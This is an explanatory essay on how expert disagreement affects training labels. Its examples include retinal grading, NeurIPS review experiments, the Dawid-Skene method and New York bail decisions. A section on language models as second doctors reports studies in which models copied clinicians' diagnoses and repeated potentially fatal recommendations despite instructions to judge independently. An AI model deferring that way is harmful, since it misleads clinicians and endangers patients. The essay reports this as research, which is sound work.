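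The two methods can give different answers because doctors may know things about a patient that the model doesn't. Suppose that two equally common groups of patients have photographs that look the same to the model. Doctors who know the patients' medical histories give everyone in the first group a 2 and everyone in the second group a 3, so they never disagree about a patient. The diagnostic model can only predict a 50 percent chance of each grade, which implies a lot of disagreement:

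$$U = 1 - (0.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 0.5$$

The direct model has a $U$ of 0 in every training example from these groups, so it correctly learns to predict 0.

Raghu and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let $x$ be what the model sees, $o$ everything the doctors see, and $p(o)$ the shares of doctors who would give each grade. Then

$$U\big(\mathbb{E}[p(o) \mid x]\big) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[U(p(o)) \mid x\big]$$

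The left side is what an ideal diagnostic model implies, and the right side is what an ideal direct model predicts. The inequality holds because mixing different groups of patients can only add to the apparent disagreement. The excess is the variance in the share of doctors choosing each grade, taken across patients who look alike to the model and summed over the grades. In the example, the share for each of the two grades is either 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.25, so the excess is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

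The excess causes trouble because it is larger for some photographs than for others. If it were the same for every patient, a hospital could still use the diagnostic model to rank patients.

The table compares the best version of each method. Each score is the chance that a model ranks a random photograph with the problem above a random one without it, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| What the model had to detect | Calculated from a diagnostic model | Predicted directly |
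|---|---|---|
| Doctors' grades often differ | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Doctors' grades vary widely | 70.6% | 74.8% |
| The majority grade differs from an expert panel's | 79.0% | 81.0% |
| The same, when the majority saw no disease | 81.3% | 84.6% |

Direct prediction was consistently better, though not by much. Missing information may not be the main reason for its advantage. In another experiment, Raghu and colleagues blurred ordinary images and generated labels that disagreed more when the blur was stronger. Nothing was hidden from the model, yet the direct method scored 6 points higher on one set of images and 12 points higher on another. Training a model on the quantity one wants to know may help in itself.

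The training labels were crude. Raghu and colleagues labelled a photograph as high in disagreement if $U$ was above 0.3. With five or fewer grades, a single dissent is enough to exceed that threshold, so a photograph with three grades had more chances to get this label than one with two. But when they replaced the high and low labels with soft targets, the score fell from 78.1 to 76.3 percent.

### Adjudicated labels

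The expert panel in the table reached its grades by adjudication, in which specialists first grade a case separately and then discuss it until they agree. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared this with a majority vote. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 eye photographs and then discussed every one they had disagreed on.

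The discussions mattered most for disease that is easy to miss. Each specialist had initially found between 74 and 82 percent of the photographs that the panel finally judged to show at least moderate retinopathy. A majority vote found 88.1 percent, and the other 11.9 percent were found only through discussion. If one specialist spots a tiny bulge in a blood vessel and two overlook it, the eye is graded as healthy by majority vote. In a discussion, the first specialist can point to the bulge and the others can look again.

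The specialists also found that the official definitions were unclear at the boundaries between grades, and they settled many disagreements by agreeing on more precise definitions. All three said they had been more precise than in everyday practice. An adjudicated label can therefore reflect a stricter standard than doctors normally apply.

A majority vote can also hide real improvements in a model. The bulges may fill a single pixel in a small image, so Krause and colleagues trained models on larger ones. Higher resolution improved the detection of mild or worse disease by less than one percentage point when measured against majority votes, but raised the score from 95.2 to 98.4 percent when measured against adjudicated grades. This is probably because the majority had missed some of the same small signs, so a model that found them got no credit.

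Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time. Krause and colleagues had more than 1.6 million training photographs, but the adjudicated development set they used to choose between versions of the model had only 3,737. Adjudicated labels also don't always reflect agreement. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), a study of Thai eye screening, a senior specialist decided alone if two others still disagreed after three rounds.

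A panel's agreement doesn't prove that it is right. The 88.1 percent figure compares the specialists' votes with their own later consensus, and nobody followed the patients to see who developed more serious disease. The consensus grade also doesn't show how hard a case was. Raghu and colleagues show two photographs that a panel graded 1, although individual doctors had all agreed on one photograph and were widely split on the other. Keeping the original grades alongside the consensus preserves both the panel's decision and how much the individual doctors disagreed.

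Raghu and colleagues used those original grades to rank photographs by difficulty, measured as the average distance between individual grades and the panel's grade. For example, grades of 1, 1, 2 and 3 are on average 0.75 away from a panel grade of 2. The best direct model's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the ranking based on all the available doctors, typically more than ten. The correlation was 0.64 for a ranking based on four doctors, 0.68 for five and 0.73 for six.

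The model was therefore about as good as five doctors at ranking cases by difficulty, but this doesn't mean that it could diagnose the cases as well as they could. The comparison favoured the doctors, because only their rankings used the panel's grade.

### Choosing which doctor to ask

Once a hospital knows a case needs another opinion, it has to choose a doctor. In *Doubting AI Predictions*, De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022) present methods for finding a doctor who is likely to disagree with an AI tool. The simpler method trains a separate model of each doctor and picks the doctor whose predicted answer is furthest from the tool's.

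The other method needs only the tool itself, provided that it learned from the doctors' past judgments. It estimates how the tool's prediction would change if one doctor's judgments had counted slightly more in training:

$$I_h = \left.\frac{\partial P(\text{yes} \mid x)}{\partial \varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the extra weight on doctor $h$'s judgments. If the tool answers yes, the method picks the doctor with the most negative $I_h$, whose past judgments shift the tool's output most towards no.

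De-Arteaga and colleagues tested both methods on 98 cases in which six doctors had judged the quality of magnified images of the cervix. When the doctors were divided, the second method found one who disagreed with the tool 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the separate models, a difference of about five cases. The second method also spread the requests more evenly among the doctors.

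The test counts any disagreement as a success, even when the doctor is wrong. If the tool is usually correct, most doctors who disagree with it will be wrong, though their reasons may still help the doctor in charge. A hospital may do better if it also considers the doctors' expertise. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compared strategies on 240 skin lesions and found the fewest errors when every reader had specialist training and every lesion got a second opinion. Even then, many errors remained, particularly for early melanomas.

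### Language models as the second doctor

In recent studies, language models give the second opinions themselves. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the written records of 76 emergency patients in Boston to o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Two experienced physicians worked on the same cases. Two other physicians then scored the lists of possible diagnoses without knowing whether o1 or a physician had written them. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

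| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First examination by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest when patients arrived and their records contained the least information. But Gustavo Carneiro points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model wasn't making decisions in real time or managing patients. Brodeur and colleagues also note that emergency doctors often need to decide how urgent a case is and what to do next more than they need to identify the exact diagnosis.

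*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes CaBot, a model taught to imitate the case discussions that specialists write for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Five physicians read discussions of 31 cases and correctly identified whether CaBot or a specialist had written them only 26 percent of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time, so they must often have mistaken CaBot for the human. On 22 of the cases, they also rated CaBot's discussions higher for overall quality, justification, citations and engagement. These ratings measure how convincing a discussion is, and a convincing discussion can still reach the wrong diagnosis.

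Like the skin specialists, language models are influenced by the first opinion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85 percent when they saw the model's analysis first, 82 percent when they gave their own first, and 75 percent without AI. The model alone averaged 87 percent.

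The model was supposed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3 percent when the model did. A clinician could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. When they added a clinician's list that omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, despite instructions to do their own analysis. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. Adding an expert's list that contained the correct diagnosis raised the average rate by 20.4 points, but the models may have copied the answer.

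The misleading opinions also included harmful next steps, and the models repeated an average of 32.1 percent of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. This fell to 5.3 percent when Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. Telling the models that the clinician was uncertain also helped. A simpler safeguard is to save the model's opinion before it is shown the clinician's, which would also give later researchers a record of two independent judgments.

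A hospital could also ask a model to play several specialists. *AI Consilium* (2026) tested this with eight models on cases with known diagnoses. Each model wrote opinions in different medical roles and then combined them. The study used 110 cases to calibrate an AI judge against physicians' ratings and 190 for the evaluation. The combined reports scored higher than the leading role's first opinion on all five criteria, including factual grounding and coherence. But because one model played every role on a panel, its specialists are likely to miss the same things, while a panel of different doctors might not.

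## How much expert disagreement is noise

Averaging expert judgments makes sense if experts disagree mostly by chance, but it loses information if they have different values or interpret the evidence differently. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, criticises the common practice of treating varied labels as noise, because it assumes every example has one true answer.

Most institutions judge each case only once, so their records don't show what other experts would have decided. NeurIPS has twice tested this by sending the same papers to two separate committees.

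### Two committees for one paper

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the experiment they ran as the conference's chairs in 2014. They randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions and had two committees review each paper independently. The table shows the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process.

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
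|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26 percent. To calculate kappa, we also need to know how often they would have agreed by chance. Committee 1 accepted 25.9 percent of the papers and committee 2 accepted 26.5 percent, so committees that accepted papers at random at these rates would have agreed on

$$0.259 \times 0.265 + 0.741 \times 0.735 = 0.613$$

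of them. The actual committees agreed on 123 of 166, or 0.741, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.741 - 0.613}{1 - 0.613} = 0.33$$

So the committees did better than chance, but only by a third of the possible improvement.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The committees disagreed on 203 of them (23.0 percent), and kappa was about 0.34. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, so rerunning the review would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

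The 23 percent is probably a little low, because it counts 118 papers as agreements only because their authors withdrew both copies after seeing the first reviews. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) excludes those papers and gets 26.6 percent. It also uses public scores to estimate how often two ICLR committees would disagree, and gets 20 to 25 percent for 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend. The same method, tested on NeurIPS 2021 with an assumed four reviewers per paper, gave 21.9 percent instead of 26.6, so the true rate for ICLR may also be higher than the estimate.

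A rejection is a more reliable training label than an acceptance. In 2021, one committee accepted only 14.9 percent of the papers that the other rejected. Selection for a prominent presentation was the least reliable label. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three.

### Why the committees split

After the 2021 conference, Beygelzimer and colleagues let the area chairs and their supervisors read the other committee's reviews and asked them about the split. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48 percent of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline and the committees did not really disagree. In 45 percent, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they now preferred the other committee's. Some respondents described a dispute about the value of the work. In other cases, one committee had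 found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

The right label depends on why the reviewers disagreed. A borderline paper should get a probability of acceptance near 50 percent. A dispute about value may be worth recording as a split. But if a proof is wrong, averaging in the votes of reviewers who didn't notice makes the label worse.

Reviewers often notice different things. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split the reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 experiment into separate claims and match those that made the same point. Only 34 percent of reviewers' claims also appeared in the other committee's reviews, and 81 percent of the issues were raised by only one reviewer each, so many other issues probably went unnoticed. Liu and colleagues applied a method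 that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species, and calculated that one reviewer raises about 6 percent of the issues that a long series of similar reviewers would raise.

The committees overlapped more on general evaluations (40 percent) than on concrete points (31 percent). This suggests that reviewers differ more in what they notice than in their overall opinion, although general remarks are also easier to match.

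Some criticisms were wrong. In a subset of 101 papers, the language model found that the paper refuted 18 percent of the reviewers' concrete claims. That figure may be too high, because the model read the final versions, and authors may have added material in response to the reviews.

### What reviewers have in common

Cortes and Lawrence also divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

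Here $f_i$ is the part of paper $i$'s score that all reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous reviewer $j$ generally is, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s own opinion of paper $i$. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. After a correction for generosity, the shared part accounts for 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 50 percent, of the variance, and Cortes and Lawrence call the other half subjective.

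Their own experiment suggests that the shared part is smaller. If $\rho$ is the shared proportion of one reviewer's score, the average scores of two independent committees of three should have a correlation of

$$r = \frac{3\rho}{1 + 2\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, this correlation would be 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies a $\rho$ of 0.29. Huang makes the same calculation for 2021, when the correlation was 0.586, and gets a $\rho$ of 0.26 to 0.32. One likely reason for the difference is that reviewers on a committee see one another's opinions and adjust their scores. The three-part formula then counts their convergence as agreement about the paper.

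Journal reviewers agree only weakly about the same manuscript. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average correlation between reviewers of the same manuscript was 0.34, and the average kappa was 0.17.

Kappa can be low even when experts are reliable. Suppose two raters are each right 90 percent of the time and make independent mistakes. They will agree on 82 percent of cases. If the two possible answers are equally common, their kappa is 0.64. If one answer is correct for 95 percent of cases, kappa falls to 0.25, because the raters would agree more often by chance. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) lists this among several reasons not to judge labels by agreement alone. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical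 Journal* argues that Cohen's kappa makes peer review look worse than it is. Using a different version of kappa, it found that reviewers at a German medical journal agreed substantially about which papers to accept, though not about which to reject.

Agreement figures also can't show whether reviewers disagreed by chance or on principle. In the formula above, $\epsilon_{ij}$ includes a reviewer's tiredness, specialist knowledge and taste. Any of these could have caused the near-chance agreement among Gong's management editors.

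### The highest accuracy a model can reach

Disagreement between committees limits how well any model can predict one committee's scores from the paper alone. Suppose the committees' scores are

$$s_1 = t + e_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_2 = t + e_2$$

where $t$ is what they share, and the errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent of $t$ and of each other and have the same variance. The correlation between the committees is then

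$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

The best possible model predicts $t$ exactly. Its correlation with either committee is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(t)\,\big(\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(e)\big)}} = \sqrt{r}$$

For the 2014 experiment, where $r$ was 0.55, the limit is 0.74. A perfect model would therefore match a committee better than a second committee does, because the model has no random error. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to show that models can exceed the agreement between experts, which researchers often assume is the limit.

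ReviewRL's ranking of ICLR papers had a correlation of 0.63 with the reviewers' ranking. If ICLR committees correlate as strongly as the NeurIPS committees did in 2021, noise limits this correlation to about 0.77. The model's correlation with the judgment that reviewers share would then be about 0.63/0.77, or 0.82. This estimate is rough because it applies a NeurIPS figure to ICLR.

Decisions to accept or reject have a similar limit. If a randomly chosen committee would accept a paper with probability $p$, two committees disagree about it with probability $2p(1-p)$. The best possible prediction is wrong with a probability equal to the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. This is always between half the disagreement rate and the full rate, so if committees disagree on 26 percent of papers, even a perfect model will get 13 to 26 percent of decisions wrong. If the shared part of the scores and the committees'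 errors are both normally distributed, the highest possible accuracy is about 81 percent.

If the limit on predicting such decisions from manuscripts alone is around 80 percent, a reported accuracy of 95 percent would be suspect. The test papers' decisions might have appeared in the training data, for example. The model that ranked ICLR papers by their abstracts was right about 71.9 percent of decisions. That is a better result measured against a limit of around 80 percent than against 100, but it is only slightly more accurate than rejecting every paper.

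The limit is higher for test sets that leave out difficult cases, which is how Scientific Judge could reach 88.5 percent on its pairs of ICLR papers.

A model that reads a committee's reviews can also exceed the limit, because the reviews contain that committee's errors. *Reviewer Rating Variability and Confidence and Language Model Sentiment Prediction* (Sun and Kejriwal) examines 775 ICLR papers with middling scores, of which the conference accepted 246. The 246 papers with the highest mean scores included 203 of the accepted papers. The rejected papers had more divided scores than the accepted ones. Huang found that divided scores slightly reduce a paper's chances of acceptance even when the mean is the same, so a model trained on verdicts may learn to penalise papers that split reviewers.

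The committees' agreement doesn't show that they are recognizing merit. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees would be perfectly consistent if they accepted papers according to the number of references. They also looked up citations seven years later and found that the correlation between review scores and citations was only 0.05 among 414 accepted papers and 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, but the result gives little reason to trust fine distinctions between good papers.

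AI reviewers can be more consistent without being more accurate. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models disagreed less than the NeurIPS committees, especially when the models came from the same family. In *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, Lawrence concludes that "inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". If one committee rejects a good paper by chance, the next may accept it.

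### Estimating the right answer and the experts' reliability together

Averaging gives every expert the same weight, even if some are much more accurate than others. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed an alternative in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their method was for medical records in which several doctors have recorded the same facts about a patient and nobody knows which version is correct. It works in four steps:

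1. Guess the right answer for each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and estimate how common each answer is and how often each doctor makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Step 3 multiplies how common an answer is by how likely each doctor's response would be if that answer were right:

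$$P(z = k \mid y) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

Here $z$ is the right answer, $\pi_k$ is the share of cases where the right answer is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,y_j}$ is the chance that doctor $j$ gives the response $y_j$ when the right answer is $k$.

Suppose 20 percent of patients have a disease. The following numbers come from an example by Passonneau and Carpenter.

| Doctor | Says yes if the patient is ill | Says yes if the patient is healthy | Response for this patient |
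|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Yes |
| B | 65% | 30% | Yes |
| C | 90% | 20% | No |

The two possibilities have these relative weights:

$$\text{ill: } 0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.10 = 0.00975$$

$$\text{healthy: } 0.8 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 \times 0.80 = 0.0768$$

The probability that the patient is ill is 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11 percent, even though two of the three doctors said yes. The probability is this low because the disease is uncommon, A and B often give false alarms, and C rarely misses a case.

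Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the doctors make their mistakes independently. Suppose A and B trained together and both overlook the same early sign of the disease, while C recognises it. A and B will nearly always agree, so the method will rate them as reliable and C as unreliable, and will give C's correct answers too little weight. Adding more doctors with the same training would increase the probability the method assigns to the wrong answer.

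*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found this problem in AI models that judged whether statements were true. It used the Dawid-Skene method to estimate the highest rate at which two models would agree on a false claim. For some pairs, the actual rate was higher than the estimate.

A simple formula shows how much evidence a panel loses when its members' errors have an average correlation of $c$:

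$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.206, so together they provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of roughly 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Human experts who learned from the same textbooks could also make correlated errors.

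Newer methods are meant to account for bias that judges share. *JABER* (2026), for example, estimates both the chance that the judges share a bias and the chance that a label is correct. But judges who share a mistake can produce the same votes as judges who share knowledge. To tell the difference, a developer needs either extra assumptions or answers from a source that is unlikely to share the mistake.

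### Doctors who judge the same AI answer

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, February 2026) looks for the sources of disagreement among doctors who judged AI answers in HealthBench, OpenAI's dataset of health conversations with AI models. The doctors decided whether each answer met a given criterion, such as one about referring emergencies. The analysis covers 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments by 186 doctors. Two doctors judged most cases, and the doctors disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

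| Source of variation in the judgments | Share |
|---|---|
| Which doctor judged | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they applied | 15.8% |
| Neither | 81.8% |

The largest figure, 81.8 percent, is a share of all the variation in the judgments, including variation that doctors agree about because some AI answers are clearly better than others. It therefore doesn't mean that 81.8 percent of the disagreement is unexplained.

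Two doctors judging the same case disagreed about 22 percent of the time. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance was 0.18, so roughly 60 percent of the variation was between doctors who judged the same case. The doctor's identity explained only 2.4 percent of the variation, so correcting for how strict each doctor is in general would remove almost none of the disagreement.

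Missing information was a more promising explanation. A separate group of doctors had labelled some conversations by type of uncertainty. When the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the doctors disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases. When the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge, they disagreed on 13.4 percent, almost the same as the 13.2 percent for conversations with no uncertainty. Doctors may find it easy to agree that an answer should admit when the evidence is unclear.

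Even so, these categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't tell how much of the rest was chance, because no doctor judged the same case twice.

### Asking the same expert twice

Researchers can separate chance from lasting differences between experts by having each expert judge the same cases twice. Suppose two doctors disagree on 22 percent of cases. Several months later, when they have forgotten their first answers, they judge the same cases again. If each doctor contradicts their own first answer on 20 percent of cases, chance accounts for 20/22, or 91 percent, of the disagreement between them. If each does so on only 5 percent, chance accounts for 23 percent. This works because two doctors' answers contain the same random variation as one doctor's repeated answers, plus any lasting difference between the doctors.

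Chance seems to matter a great deal in some cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not clearly cancerous) repeated their first diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. In a different study, pathologists' diagnoses of such biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 48 percent of the time. According to *Consistency is Key* (2023), researchers in fields such as physiotherapy often measure how consistently people repeat their own judgments, but researchers rarely do so when labeling text for language models.

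Two experts may consistently disagree because one repeatedly misses the same sign or applies a stricter threshold, rather than because they differ on principle. Researchers can investigate the cause by letting the experts exchange evidence, giving them more information and asking for their reasons. In a court's split decisions, signed votes show whether the same judges take the same side in similar cases.

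| Result of the test | Likely cause of the disagreement | Suitable label |
|---|---|---|
| Experts often contradict their own earlier answers | Chance | The average of several judgments |
| Experts agree after they compare evidence | Someone missed or misread something | The answer they agree on |
| Experts agree once they receive more information | The record was incomplete | A new judgment from a fuller record |
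| Experts keep their answers despite having the same evidence | Different values or interpretations | A soft label, or a separate model of each expert |

Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence if a junior expert may have deferred to a senior one, so researchers should also collect private answers afterwards.

These tests need not be expensive. If experts judged 300 cases twice and contradicted themselves on 10 percent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. A developer could test a small sample like this before deciding how to label the rest of the records.

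## Comparing verdicts with outcomes in bail and medicine

Bail allows an unusually direct comparison of the two kinds of label because researchers can train one model on verdicts and another on outcomes, then compare both with the judges. After an arrest, a U.S. judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on whether the judge predicts that the defendant would return to court and commit no new crimes if released. Court records later show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done.

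### One hundred defendants who look alike

Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record, so a model can't tell them apart. The judge also knows whether a relative came to the hearing and promised to bring the defendant back to court, which the data don't contain.

| | Relative came | No relative | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Released | 60 | 10 | 70 |
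| Released and missed court | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Jailed | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Jailed, but would have missed court (never seen) | 0 | 15 | 15 |

A developer who trains a model on the 70 released defendants will find that 11 of them, or 16 percent, missed court. The true risk for the whole group of 100 is 26 percent. If a court trusted the model and released everyone, 26 defendants would miss court instead of the expected 16.

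The model can also rank people wrongly. Suppose judges release everyone in a second group, and 20 percent of that group miss court. Because judges had already detained many of the riskiest people in the first group, the model will treat that group as safer, although it is riskier.

In symbols, the developer wants $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the chance that someone with the recorded facts $X$ misses court. Training on released defendants gives $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$ instead, where $D=1$ means that the judge released the person. A standard correction gives each released defendant a weight of

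$$w = \frac{1}{P(D=1 \mid X)}$$

If judges release a quarter of the people with a certain record, each person released counts four times. This weighting works when judges rely only on recorded facts. It leaves the table's estimate at 11/70, because all 70 released defendants get the same weight.

The correction also fails if judges never release a certain kind of defendant, since there are no released defendants of that kind to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

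### New York City's bail judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 758,000 bail decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released roughly 74 percent of the defendants, and about 15 percent of those released missed a court date. State law required judges to consider only this risk, so the researchers trained their main model to predict missed court dates, which they called "crime" for short. The model received the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

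Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released missed court. This figure doesn't rely on guesses about jailed defendants, because it counts only those who were released.

The researchers tested whether the model could choose better than judges by using differences in how lenient judges are. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and count the ten that the model rates as riskiest as jailed. The other 80 went free, so their outcomes are known and can be compared with those of the 80 the strict judge released.

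Strict judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. If they had followed the model, they could have prevented as many missed hearings while jailing about 48 percent as many extra people.

The best-known results come from a broader simulation in which the model ranks all the defendants and releases those with the lowest risk. Crime fell by up to 24.7 percent with the same share of defendants in jail, or the court could jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. These figures need more caution than the comparison between judges because the model releases some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate their behaviour from released defendants with similar records. As in the table, this can make jailed people look safer than they are. The comparison between judges avoids this problem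 but can test only a policy that jails more people than the lenient judges did.

Judges might also care about things the model didn't predict, such as violence or racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

### A model of the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions. Using its predictions to decide whom to release produced better results than the judges' own decisions, much as Goldberg's models had outperformed the clinicians they imitated.

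The second model had only the recorded facts, while the judges also saw the defendants and heard their lawyers. If the judges had used this information well, a model without it should have done worse. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore conclude that the unrecorded influences on judges, which could include a defendant's appearance or the judge's own mood, mostly added noise. The judge's private knowledge was valuable in the example of the 100 defendants, but in New York, judges' reactions to what they alone could see seem to have made their decisions worse on average.

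However, imitating the judges captured only part of the possible gain, because the model reproduced their mistakes about which recorded facts signal risk. It would learn to recommend releasing many of the riskiest defendants because judges had released them.

The average also hides large differences between judges. Economists later studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, and they were more likely to use relevant private information. A developer who pools all the judges' decisions would lose most of what the better judges know.

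### Later tests on New York data

A judge could still defend a surprising decision by pointing to facts missing from the data. The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a test that allows for such facts, and the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied it to the New York data that Kleinberg and colleagues used.

Suppose a judge releases some defendants from group A, 40 percent of whom miss court, and jails some from group B. The decisions of more lenient judges show that at most 30 percent of those jailed would have missed court if released. Whatever the judge knew about each person, jailing the group A defendants and releasing the group B defendants instead would have reduced the rate of missed hearings. The judge must have misjudged the risk, unless the judge had another reason to treat the groups differently.

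According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes of this kind. The rest may also make mistakes, because the test identifies judges only when no private information could explain their decisions.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, address the training problem itself. They also use differences between judges, but to estimate how all defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose three judges release 70, 80 and 90 percent of similar defendants, and 16, 18 and 20 percent of those released get into trouble. If the trend continues in a straight line, the misconduct rate would be 22 percent for a judge who released everyone. They use the same idea to estimate how misconduct relates to each recorded fact, such as a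 previous conviction.

A conventional model trained on released defendants gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. The gap came partly from the inputs. Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same likelihood of misconduct, a difference that could reflect biased policing and prosecution. Arnold and colleagues adjusted the inputs to remove such differences and corrected for the missing outcomes. The new model eliminated the gap and had a 12.1 percent lower mean squared error.

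The improvement in accuracy is also an estimate. Nobody observed what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had to use the same kind of extrapolation to measure the errors. Still, the result suggests that naive training on outcomes causes a substantial loss of accuracy in practice, and that developers can recover some of it when cases are randomly assigned to decision-makers.

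### Training on patients' pain

In some areas of medicine, the outcome is known for every patient. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale that dates from the 1950s. Black patients report more pain on average than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something in the knee that the scale doesn't measure.

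In 2021 Emma Pierson, Jure Leskovec and others tested this by training a model on patients' reports of pain instead of radiologists' grades. For each X-ray, the model predicted the pain score the patient had given that knee. Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes a collection of more than 35,000 images from over 4,000 patients, almost 20 percent of them Black. The researchers trained the model on 2,877 patients and tested it on another 1,295, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*.

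The researchers then measured how much of the racial gap in pain disappeared when they compared patients whose knees looked equally damaged. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9 percent of the gap, and the model's predictions for 43 percent. If Black patients reported pain 10 points worse on average, for instance, the gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade but 5.7 points among patients with the same model score. The results for lower-income and less-educated patients were similar.

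A model that imitated the radiologists perfectly would have accounted for the same 9 percent as they did, because the scale left out the relevant signs. The model trained on patients' reports was able to find those signs.

The model did worse when the researchers removed all the Black patients from its training data than when they trained it on equally large samples that included them. Removing lower-income or less-educated patients had the same effect. An outcome label can therefore correct experts' mistakes about a group only if the data include enough of its members.

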